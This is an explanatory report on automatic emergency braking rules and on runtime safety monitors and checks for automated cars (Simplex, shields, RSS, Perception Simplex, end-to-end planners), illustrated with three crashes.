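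Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 6 mph. NHTSA estimated that this would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year among pedestrians alone. It also refused to let cars pass by succeeding in only some of their runs, such as five out of seven, which makes the standard considerably stricter. A car that avoids contact in 95 per cent of runs would almost always pass a five-out-of-seven test, but it would avoid contact in all seven runs only 70 per cent of the time.

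The companies' reasoning is sound for a given set of sensors, because a carmaker that needs near-perfect results will make its system more sensitive, which causes more false alarms. Better perception can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, and NHTSA was relying on carmakers to improve it. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety test provided some evidence that they could. When vehicles approached a stationary car at 43 mph, the share that avoided it in every run rose from 10 per cent for model year 2023 to 56 per cent for model year 2024. But the test counted only avoided collisions, so it does not show whether carmakers improved perception or simply made their systems more sensitive.

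In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review FMVSS 127, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The case is on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the compliance date for most carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Early tests of 2025 models had shown that AEB still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

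The extension is only a proposal, so the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The agency is taking comments for 60 days and has asked for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking. It lacked this data when it rejected the companies' objections in 2024. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety as calling the extension an "unnecessary delay". The two Ford crashes also happened at high speed in the dark, and the NTSB considers them within the range of situations that the standard addresses.

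### Responses between nothing and full braking

A car can begin to brake while it checks whether a hazard is real, then release the brakes if it isn't. A suppression rule excludes this option by making braking all or nothing. The table compares three ways a car travelling at 43 mph could act during a one-second check, when a stationary hazard appears 26 metres ahead, the last point at which the car could brake in time to stop. After the check, the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared if the hazard is real.

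| Response during the check | Result if the hazard is real | Speed lost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| No braking | Impact at 37 mph | None |
| Braking at 0.25 g | Impact at 29 mph | 5 to 6 mph |
| Braking at 7 m/s² | Stops in time | 16 mph |

Mild braking removes about two-fifths of the impact energy. If the hazard isn't real, the car has braked about as hard as the federal false-activation tests allow.

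Full braking prevents the collision, and a false alarm does less harm than one might expect if the car releases the brakes after a second. The car loses 16 mph, which is within the range that Tesla drivers typically reported, although more abruptly than in most of those cases. A driver following one second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, would then need to brake at only about 2 metres per second squared. If the car in front continued to a complete stop, the same driver would hit it unless their car could brake much harder.

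This weakens the case for a hold with no braking. After a second of unneeded braking, the car can speed up again, but it can't recover braking time lost to a delay. Repeated jolts would still annoy people, as the Tesla complaints show, and the car could still come to a halt if the cause of a false detection persisted. A sensible design would brake gently on weak evidence and harder as the evidence grows or time runs out.

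An early alert does even less harm when it is wrong, so the software can issue one at a lower probability of danger. But the alert has to come sooner, when the software's prediction is less certain. At 43 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must hear it at least 2.9 seconds before impact. An alert is also of little use if nobody in the car is ready to respond.

The car can also slow down when it is unsure what it has detected. In Tempe, the software began switching its label for Herzberg 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 metres away. If the car had then started slowing from 44 mph at 2 metres per second squared, by the time the software recognised the emergency it would have been travelling at 32 mph with about 28 metres left. It could have stopped in about 20 metres even under Uber's original limits on braking and jerk, so the hold would not have applied.

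If the object had turned out to be harmless, the car would have lost about 12 mph in 2.6 seconds. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often labels alternate for objects near the car's lane, which Uber could have checked in its logs.

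## Independent safety monitors and what they depend on

Engineers can also leave the main driving software unchanged and add a safety monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks the software and can override it. Nobody can yet prove that a large learned model will detect every pedestrian, but a monitor can be small enough for engineers to analyse completely. Volvo's emergency braking would have been a separate layer of this kind in Tempe if Uber had left it on. Proofs that such monitors work depend on assumptions, especially about what the sensors detect and how early.

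### Simplex and the doer/checker pattern

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered for control systems. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to prove correct. A small, verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not change, add or delete items, then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

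No quick test can show whether a steering command is correct. Simplex instead uses the system's current state to predict where the command would lead. If the command might make the system unstable, Simplex rejects it and a simple, reliable controller takes over. Otherwise, Simplex executes the command, even if nobody can tell whether it was correct.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its main flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service for over 25 years on the Boeing 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

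The guarantee requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time and keeps working under every fault the engineers have assumed. It also requires a correct measurement of the system's state, which is easier to get for an aircraft's speed and attitude than for everything on a street. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

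Philip Koopman and other safety engineers use a related pattern called doer/checker. The doer is the complex software that plans the car's path. The checker tests each plan against a safety envelope, a set of limits such as staying on road surface that the checker classifies as free of obstacles. If a plan breaks a limit, the checker blocks it and starts a fallback, such as stopping in the lane. The checker does not have to find a route to the destination, so it can be much simpler than the doer, and engineers can concentrate their most rigorous work on it. The checker keeps plans outside the envelope from reaching the brakes or steering, provided that the envelope is right, the checker's information is correct and a safe fallback always exists.

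The need for a fallback limits the car's speed. If the fallback is to stop, the car must always drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the checker reliably detects an obstacle.

### Shields for learned controllers

A shield applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the car never enters a junction on red".

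An algorithm treats these inputs as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the system chooses its response. It finds every state from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to such a state.

The paper's example is a tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opened it at 94 litres, the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve was allowed to close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though that level is still acceptable.

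Engineers can place the shield before the controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces only unsafe actions. The second arrangement also works with a controller that has finished learning, but the shield has to stay in place because the controller may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation. Both results depend on the model of the environment. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the algorithm counts the game as won and the guarantee no longer holds. If the model included the assumption in Uber's rule that an unidentified object stays where it is, the proof would still be valid, but the shield would let the car drive on towards someone walking into its lane.

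Tools for building shields have become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. Its demonstrations use small grid worlds, where an agent has to avoid lava on slippery ground or escape a pursuer. The program that runs a grid world contains its rules, so the tool can derive the model from them. For a street, engineers have to write the model themselves, including what pedestrians might do.

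### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of explicit driving limits that a safety monitor can check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a developer of driver assistance and automated driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that test mileage cannot establish safety, because a developer would have to drive about thirty billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one fatal accident in a billion hours, and start again after each change to the planning software.

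RSS formalises five common-sense rules, such as not hitting someone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate by at most a, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

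The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. In the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula ensures that it never closes completely. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again. A stationary rear car must not start moving while the distance is unsafe. The distance always becomes unsafe before a collision, and at that moment the rear car still has enough room to respond.

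Suppose a car at 71 mph (31.7 metres per second) approaches a stopped car, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b = 6 metres per second squared. It covers 15.9 metres during the response time at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres through acceleration. It is then travelling at 32.7 metres per second and needs another 89.3 metres to stop. The front car is stationary, so the last term is zero and the safe distance is about 105 metres.

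The Ford in Philadelphia registered the stopped Elantra at 15 metres. At 71 mph it would have covered that distance within the response time, so a car following this rule might not have braked before impact. With the same values, 15 metres is a safe distance only up to 22 mph. The road offered an unobstructed view of at least 160 metres, which was enough for the rule to work, but the car registered the Elantra too late for the rule to help.

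The formula also does not protect against an obstacle hidden by the car ahead. If both cars are travelling at 71 mph and B is 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 42 metres, which is enough if the front car brakes. If the front car instead swerves around a stopped car at the last moment, as the Genesis may have done in Philadelphia, the rear car needs 105 metres to stop. Even with immediate detection, it would hit the stopped car at more than 50 mph. The RSS rule about limited visibility could require a gap of 105 metres, but that is more than three seconds at that speed, and other drivers would often move into it.

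Choosing B involves the same compromise. Raising it from 8 to 10 increases the safe distance behind a car at the same speed from 42 to 55 metres. If B is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these parameters, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is safe and optimal in the longitudinal direction. It also derives code from the model in a way that preserves the safety proof. This makes errors in the formula or its implementation less likely, but it doesn't help a car that detects an obstacle too late.

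### Detecting obstacles without labels

A monitor with its own sensing can catch objects that the main system misses. Bansal, Kim and colleagues established strict limits for a conventional lidar algorithm with no neural network in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), and built a complete monitor around it in *Perception Simplex* (2022).

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, compares neighbouring lidar beams, one above the other. On a flat road, a line between the points where two such beams land is nearly horizontal. If the upper beam hits an upright object instead, the line is steep. The algorithm treats a change of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle. From the height of the lidar and the angles of its beams, engineers can calculate the height of the shortest object the algorithm can detect at a given distance. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, this height was less than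 half a metre everywhere within its 75-metre range.

This calculation does not depend on what the object is. Bansal and colleagues also show formally that a car can avoid obstacles if it knows only the combined space they occupy, so their monitor does not use object labels.

In Perception Simplex, the main system drives the car and the monitor compares its own list of obstacles with the main system's list. If the main system has missed an obstacle, the monitor checks whether the car and the obstacle could meet within the time the car needs to stop. If so, it applies the brakes. It also caps the car's speed at

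√((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the car's braking, L the longest processing delay and D the distance available for stopping. Below this speed, the car never hits a stationary obstacle of the specified height that the main system has missed, as long as the assumptions about the lidar hold. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away, but not a person walking into the car's path.

With braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the highest safe speed in the group's simulation was 17.71 metres per second, about 40 mph. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The lidar had half as many beams as Waymo's, spaced farther apart, so the algorithm was certain to detect the back of a car only at short range. If an obstacle is detectable at 75 metres, as in the Waymo data, the same formula gives about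 75 mph. A better lidar can therefore nearly double the safe speed without any change to the algorithm.

The assumed delay was somewhat optimistic. In the group's measurements, the monitor usually needed about 8 milliseconds, but its two steps took up to 48. A guarantee has to account for that worst case and for the wait for the next lidar scan, which can add a tenth of a second. Together, these delays lower the limit slightly, from 40 to about 37 mph.

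### How well the monitor was tested

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. The scenes contained 7,565 records of obstacles that posed a collision risk and were not too close to the lidar. The automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was too large or misplaced, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

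This is a strong result for a simple algorithm, but the researchers made the final judgement about their own system. Many records are also of the same object in successive frames, so the test covers far fewer than 7,565 different situations.

Researchers tested the monitor in 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a vehicle in its path, using Apollo as the main system. In a third of the runs, they removed the vehicle from Apollo's detections. At starting speeds below the calculated limit, outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the first moment. Above the limit, the monitor sometimes detected the vehicle too late, and the car hit it more often.

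There is much less evidence about false alarms. The Waymo test counted missed obstacles but not false detections. In a separate simulation without deliberate faults, a car started at 1 metre per second and passed a vehicle in the next lane. The monitor caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed. A test at such a low speed provides little evidence about needless braking on a motorway.

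The proof covers how the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out noise and draw boundaries around objects. Those steps reduce false alarms but could also remove a real obstacle. A monitor that does not label objects cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a rock, so it may brake for a bag that the main system has not reported.

By the group's rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the simulated lidar, the safe speed would fall to about 27 mph in haze and 8 mph in dense fog. The car would also have to detect the drop in visibility and slow down.

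### Would these monitors have acted?

The table applies the designs to the three crashes. For San Francisco, it considers the second movement, when the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian.

| Monitor | Tempe | Philadelphia | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex for vehicle control only | No, the car was stable | No, the car was stable | No, the car was stable |
| RSS with the main system's detections | Late, when Herzberg entered the lane | Too late, at 15 metres | No, the software had lost track of the pedestrian |
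| Perception Simplex as published | No, Uber's software had detected an object | Yes, but only with a lidar | No, the pedestrian was under the car |
| Label-free monitor that brakes for every collision course | Yes, from Herzberg's measured movement | Yes, but only with a lidar | No, the pedestrian was under the car |
| Shield that keeps the car still after possible contact with a person | No, there was no contact yet | No, there was no contact yet | Yes, from the registered collision |

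The published version of Perception Simplex brakes only for objects that the main system has missed entirely. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software was tracking Herzberg, so the monitor would have found a matching object in the main system's list and done nothing. Bansal and colleagues nonetheless list Tempe among the crashes that motivated their work, and say that changing labels led the perception system to ignore the pedestrian's existence.

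This restriction is deliberate. In the paper's example, a deer jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes if the main system has missed the deer, but releases the brakes once the main system detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. Swerving or braking hard might cause a worse crash, and the monitor cannot determine whether they would. This reasoning is sensible if the main system correctly interprets what it has detected, but Uber's system did not do so.

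A monitor that kept its own tracking history and checked every object would probably have prevented the Tempe crash. The lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact. Braking from 44 mph at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car could have stopped in time if it had started 1.3 seconds before impact. By then the monitor would have recorded her positions for almost four seconds, as she walked about 6 metres in a nearly straight line.

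RSS would have helped less if it had relied on information from Uber's software. A checker that used the software's predictions would not have triggered braking until 1.5 seconds before impact. When the pedestrian entered the lane, the car was 28 metres away, and the safe distance was 45 metres under the values used above. Braking half a second later would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 29 mph.

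In Philadelphia, a label-free lidar monitor would have had the right kind of information, but the Ford relied on radar and cameras. If a lidar had detected the Elantra 57 metres ahead, as soon as the Genesis moved aside, braking at 7.5 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 72 to about 28 mph.

In San Francisco, better obstacle detection would not have stopped the second movement. The algorithm in Perception Simplex needs at least one lidar point on the ground in front of an obstacle to detect it. With Waymo's roof lidar, it therefore cannot detect anything within 6.7 metres of the sensor. Additional low sensors can cover some of this area, but they cannot detect a person under the floor of the car.

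RSS forbids a stationary car to start moving when something is too close, but this works only if perception detects the object. A shield could rely on memory instead, with a specification that after contact with anything that might be a person, the car stays still until someone confirms that the area is clear. Cruise's software had registered a collision and treated unidentified small objects as people, so it already had the information this rule requires. The rule would have kept the car still even though perception had lost the pedestrian, because a failure to detect someone would not count as confirmation that the area was clear.

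### Monitoring perception while the car drives

Recent work extends monitoring beyond obstacle detection. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) defines a safe zone around the car that changes with its speed, direction and steering angle. A majority of independent perception systems must confirm every object reported in this zone. If the systems disagree by more than a tolerance set in a hazard analysis, the monitor raises a safety flag.

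A majority vote misses fewer hazards than a rule requiring every sensor to agree. With the error rates assumed earlier for Ford's radar and camera, two sensors that must agree detect 81 per cent of stopped cars. Adding a third independent system and requiring any two to agree raises this to 97 per cent, with only about three false alarms in a million situations. In Philadelphia, where radar probably detected the Elantra but the camera registered no threat, comparing the sensors might have revealed the disagreement, but only in the last 0.4 seconds.

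Other monitors are partly learned. *EvoEye* (2026) analyses messages from perception, prediction, planning and control together to recognise patterns that precede dangerous behaviour. It also collects informative new driving situations and uses them to improve the monitor. This suits the Tempe crash better than checking perception alone, because the mistake lay in how the system predicted the path when the label changed. But a learned monitor that keeps changing is much harder to verify than a short geometric check.

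*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) combines the two approaches. Engineers write formal specifications that refer to a model's learned internal representations, so they don't need a separate estimate of every object's position and speed. The logic is precise, but the alerts are only as reliable as the learned representations. Monitors like these seem more useful for slowing the car or alerting an operator than for guaranteeing safety.

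### Shared failures, needless stops and conflicting commands

A second system adds much less protection if the same conditions can make both systems fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. Suppose each fails dangerously once in about 32,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1 per cent of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often.

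Ford's adaptive cruise control and collision avoidance functions could both brake the car, but they did not have independent sets of sensors. According to NHTSA, both used cameras and radar to detect and classify objects. A stopped car in the dark could therefore make both fail at once. The best remedy is to use sensors that work differently. Lidar provides its own light and works at night, while radar works better in fog. Bansal and colleagues left the combination of several verifiable sensors to future work, so their proof still depends on lidar alone.

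Another objection is that monitors make cars too cautious. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that Perception Simplex can considerably degrade performance even when the main system has no fault, and that its only response is a full stop. In their new design, the monitor first sends the main system the limits its plan violates and requests another plan. It stops the car only if the new plan is also unsafe, so the car might slow down or change lanes instead of stopping in traffic.

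The car can follow only the original plan, the revised plan or the monitor's own fallback. It follows either of the first two only after the monitor has approved it, and the proof assumes the fallback is safe. The proof therefore requires that the monitor never approves an unsafe plan and that a safe fallback always exists. Checking and revising the plan must also leave enough time to brake. If this took half a second, a car at 45 mph would travel another 10 metres, so the monitor would have to intervene that much earlier.

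The new design also lets the monitor use some output from the main system, such as lane markings, which could help it ignore obstacles outside the car's lane. Safety standards normally prohibit a verified monitor from relying on unverified learned software, but Bansal and colleagues set out conditions for an exception. The simplest case is a function that neither depends on the main system's obstacle detection nor feeds into it. By that definition, lane and obstacle detection can count as independent even if they use the same camera, so engineers still have to consider a dirty lens or a camera failure.

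Commands from two systems can also conflict, which Uber gave as one reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how a monitor can recognise a danger without preventing a crash. In one simulated encounter with animals crossing the road, an RSS monitor requested braking, but the software that chose between plans scored the original plan higher. The car braked later and hit the animals. In the same encounter, *AutoAgent0*'s own system blocked forward movement until the animals had crossed. In another encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the RSS monitor did prevent the collision. These are two selected examples, but they show that a monitor needs authority over the brakes as well as correct information.

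RSS resolves conflicts about speed by calculating a limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle and applying the strictest one. This satisfies all the limits, because none of them requires the car to accelerate. A similar rule could settle disagreements between a main system and its monitor by having the car always follow the command to brake harder, but a false alarm from either system would then slow the car. Steering conflicts are harder to resolve, since a car cannot steer left and right at the same time.

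### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic systems in cars, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken component or a software bug, but not hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Uber's one-second hold and Ford's rule for stationary vehicles were both deliberate, and both could cause harm without a malfunction.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this gap under the term "safety of the intended functionality". Developers have to identify the limitations of the sensors and algorithms, and the conditions that could make those limitations dangerous. For Uber, one such condition would have been a person pushing a bicycle across the road between junctions. Developers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. They then improve the system or restrict its use, test it in known hazardous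 scenarios and search for unknown ones. The standard leaves developers to justify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers automated vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it would apply to a robotaxi but not to BlueCruise. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It also requires an independent assessment of that case. The company must track indicators of whether its assumptions still hold on the road. If a safety case relied on a monitor detecting every obstacle taller than half a metre within 75 metres, the company could count how often the monitor missed one. The standard does not prescribe a particular monitor or a minimum driving performance.

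ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. The document supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on setting safety requirements for learned components, managing their training and test data, analysing their errors and monitoring them after release. Developers must also argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk from these components is acceptable. A monitor can be part of that argument, but developers then need evidence that it detects the errors it is meant to catch.

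All three documents appeared after the Tempe crash, and US law does not generally require companies to follow them. They also leave the choice of design to the developer. A company could probably meet them with a monitor that shares its sensors with the main system, if it showed that the resulting risk was acceptable.

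## Written rules in systems that are learned end to end

In Uber's 2018 design, learned models identified what was around the car, and largely hand-written software decided how the car should respond. Several developers have since switched to learned models for most of those decisions too. According to 42HOW's *End-to-End*, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets with a single neural network. Version 12 reached ordinary customers in late January 2024. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla made the same change for highways at the end of September 2024.

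Systems that are learned end to end still use written rules, but in different roles than before. Some rules supply information to the learned planner, some check its output, and others shape its training or determine whether a new version is ready for the road.

### Where the rules are now

Maps still bring written traffic rules into the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's detailed maps as an additional input, much like a sensor. Tesla's network also receives maps and navigation data, according to a post by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Uber's planner had to obey the turn restrictions in its map, but a learned planner can weigh a restriction against its other inputs, so the map alone does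 not guarantee that the car will comply.

Waymo therefore also has a separate onboard layer that tests every path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks them or risks a collision. This is the doer/checker pattern, but Waymo calls its checker "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It is not the small, fully analysable kind of checker, and learned components may help judge whether a path breaks a written limit.

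The checker may also share errors with the planner. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If that model misses a pedestrian, the signals could omit the pedestrian too. Neither post explains how much the checker relies on these signals or whether it has any perception of its own.

Nvidia runs two driving systems side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end system paired with a "parallel classical safety stack" that duplicates sensing, planning and execution. Nvidia calls the perception and planning software in the second system safety-certified. Separate perception should reduce shared errors, although both systems could still fail if they depend on the same camera and it is blinded. Kani does not explain which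 system prevails when they disagree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components, and this evaluator may make that choice.

Mobileye uses separate learned models for sensing, planning and acting, and keeps its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) driving limits as written formulas. The company says RSS encodes principles "that don't need to be learned" (Mobileye, *Compound AI*, 2025). It is also developing a slower layer that interprets the wider context, separate from the fast, safety-critical decisions (Schwiger, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). General Motors also favours a compromise between separate modules and a single network (GM, *Compound AI*, 2026).

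Elluswamy does not mention a rule-based check on the network's steering and acceleration commands in his account of FSD, though Tesla could have one. Written thresholds do remain around the network. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about a "Vision Failsafe" with training data and a classification cut-off. Apparently, a learned classifier estimates whether the cameras' view is clear enough, and a threshold determines when the failsafe reacts. Uber's emergency braking also applied a written rule to the output of a learned system.

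Wayve, a British developer that supplies carmakers, has published less about its onboard rules. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one network replaces the hand-engineered modules, though the design must still support a safety case. Wayve also has a "safety licensing" step before it puts software on the road. Kendall does not say whether any written limits remain in the car. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes a Wayve car that a human driver was responsible for supervising.

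During development, engineers can turn a rule into a score. Waymo's Critic, an automated evaluation system, looks for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving in simulation and on the road, and its feedback helps train the planner. A planner trained this way learns to avoid penalties but may still accept a small risk of one. Suppose a planner loses 100 points for entering a junction on red and earns 1 for getting through without waiting. It scores best by going whenever it estimates the chance that the light is red at below 1 per cent. An onboard limit can block the car regardless of the score, but engineers must still decide how certain the software has to be about the light.

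### The case for learning the whole task

Elluswamy argues that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. He gives the example of chickens about to cross the road and geese that are staying put. A human driver can see the difference, but if a perception module reports only "bird, stationary", the planner never receives that information. In a single network, training can adjust every stage according to how well the car drives. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as saying that this optimises "the entire network holistically".

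The Tempe crash is a good example of information lost in a hand-off. The lidar measured Herzberg's steady movement, but label changes triggered resets that kept Uber's software from using that information. A network without that hand-off would have had no label change to trigger a reset.

A system learned end to end could still have made a mistake similar to Uber's. Most things in a travel lane follow the lane, so a network trained on ordinary traffic might learn the same expectation that Uber wrote down as a goal. If its training data included few people pushing bicycles across dark roads, the network might give too little weight to their sideways movement. Engineers would then have more trouble finding the error, because no rule would state the expectation.

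Developers can also avoid the loss without giving up labels. Waymo trains the parts of its model together and passes detailed learned representations between them, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features that other software can check. The Tempe crash is therefore a much stronger argument against making a planner depend on a single label than against using labels at all.

Those who favour end-to-end learning also say that rules keep multiplying but never cover every rare case. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. Elluswamy describes a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane would need an exception for puddles, then others for parked vans and fallen branches. Tesla instead trains its network on human driving, from which the network can learn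 such trade-offs.

A check on the consequences needs fewer exceptions. If passing the puddle takes four seconds at 10 metres per second, and an oncoming car could be travelling at 20 metres per second, the two cars could close a distance of 120 metres. The check can allow the manoeuvre, whatever the obstacle is, if the oncoming lane is visibly clear for 120 metres plus a margin. Engineers do not have to anticipate the puddle, but the check needs a reliable measurement of the clear distance.

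Kendall objects even to this kind of combination. He says that adding hard constraints or a rule-based system to an end-to-end network often produces "the worst of both worlds", or at least more cost and complexity. His objection is reasonable for badly chosen limits, since a check that blocks a sound plan can leave a car stopped in traffic, but it is less persuasive for a limit that rarely intervenes and prevents a serious crash when it does.

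Dickmann, who worked on automated driving for two decades, gives a practical reason for the change. Older modular designs required parts of the engineering and the safety case to be redone for each new region or vehicle model, and a single trained model could reduce that work. In his view, the difficulty then shifts to selecting data, evaluating the model and explaining its behaviour to European regulators.

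### The case for a limit that people can read

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). A car with such a model could plan around a vehicle that does not exist or drive towards one that does. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) presents the choice of design as a trade-off between bias and variance. Built-in structure can make a system err in a consistent way, as Uber's lane-following goal did, while a model with little structure may behave erratically in situations its training data barely covered.

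Elluswamy's figures show how hard the learning problem is. Seven cameras, each recording 36 frames a second at 5 million pixels a frame, produce about 1.5 billion inputs over 30 seconds if each patch of 25 pixels counts as one input. Maps, sound and motion data bring his total to about 2 billion, which the network must reduce to two outputs, steering and acceleration. He acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to learn the right causes without also learning coincidences. Tesla has a huge amount of data for this purpose, but more data does not remove a coincidence that holds throughout it.

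Two federal information requests show that a written limit is easier to examine than a learned one. NHTSA asked Ford to justify its speed thresholds. For Tesla's failsafe, it asked for the size of the training sets, the numbers of correct and false triggers, the cut-offs, and ten random training examples of each triggering condition. Tesla's answers could show how often the classifier fails in fog, but not necessarily why it failed in a particular case.

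A written limit is also easier to fix than learned behaviour. When Uber raised its jerk limit, anyone could calculate the effect on braking, but retraining a network to fix one behaviour can change others. NHTSA noted that Tesla's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a metric, and asked for a definition. In software, a regression is usually something that used to work but became worse after an update.

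One of NHTSA's FSD investigations includes several incidents at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA says in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that it understands Tesla has since addressed the problem there, but it does not say whether Tesla retrained the network, corrected a map or added a rule. Correcting the map would help only at that junction, while retraining might help at others or cause new errors elsewhere.

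Readable rules have limits too. Anyone could have understood Ford's speed threshold for stationary vehicles, but the owner's manual did not mention it. A rule can also be simple to state but hard to apply. Capping a car's speed in active school zones takes one line of code, but the car first has to recognise that the zone is active. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in these zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

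### Testing whether the check helps

The most direct test would run the same learned planner through the same situations with and without a rule-based check. Waymo, Nvidia and Mobileye do not report such a test in their descriptions of these designs. Kani points out that Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025, but Euro NCAP tested the complete car, not each driving system separately.

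The Perception Simplex simulations are more relevant, but they tested only how well a monitor responds when a modular system fails to detect a vehicle. They did not measure how often an end-to-end planner would choose a dangerous path, or how many good paths a check would reject.

Crash rates on real roads cannot easily fill this gap in the evidence. Waymo says its cars have had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. In its December 2025 post, Waymo does not explain how it matched the roads, the vehicles or the definition of a serious injury in this comparison. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures the combined effect of the planner, the check, lidar, radar, detailed maps and Waymo's choice of where to operate.

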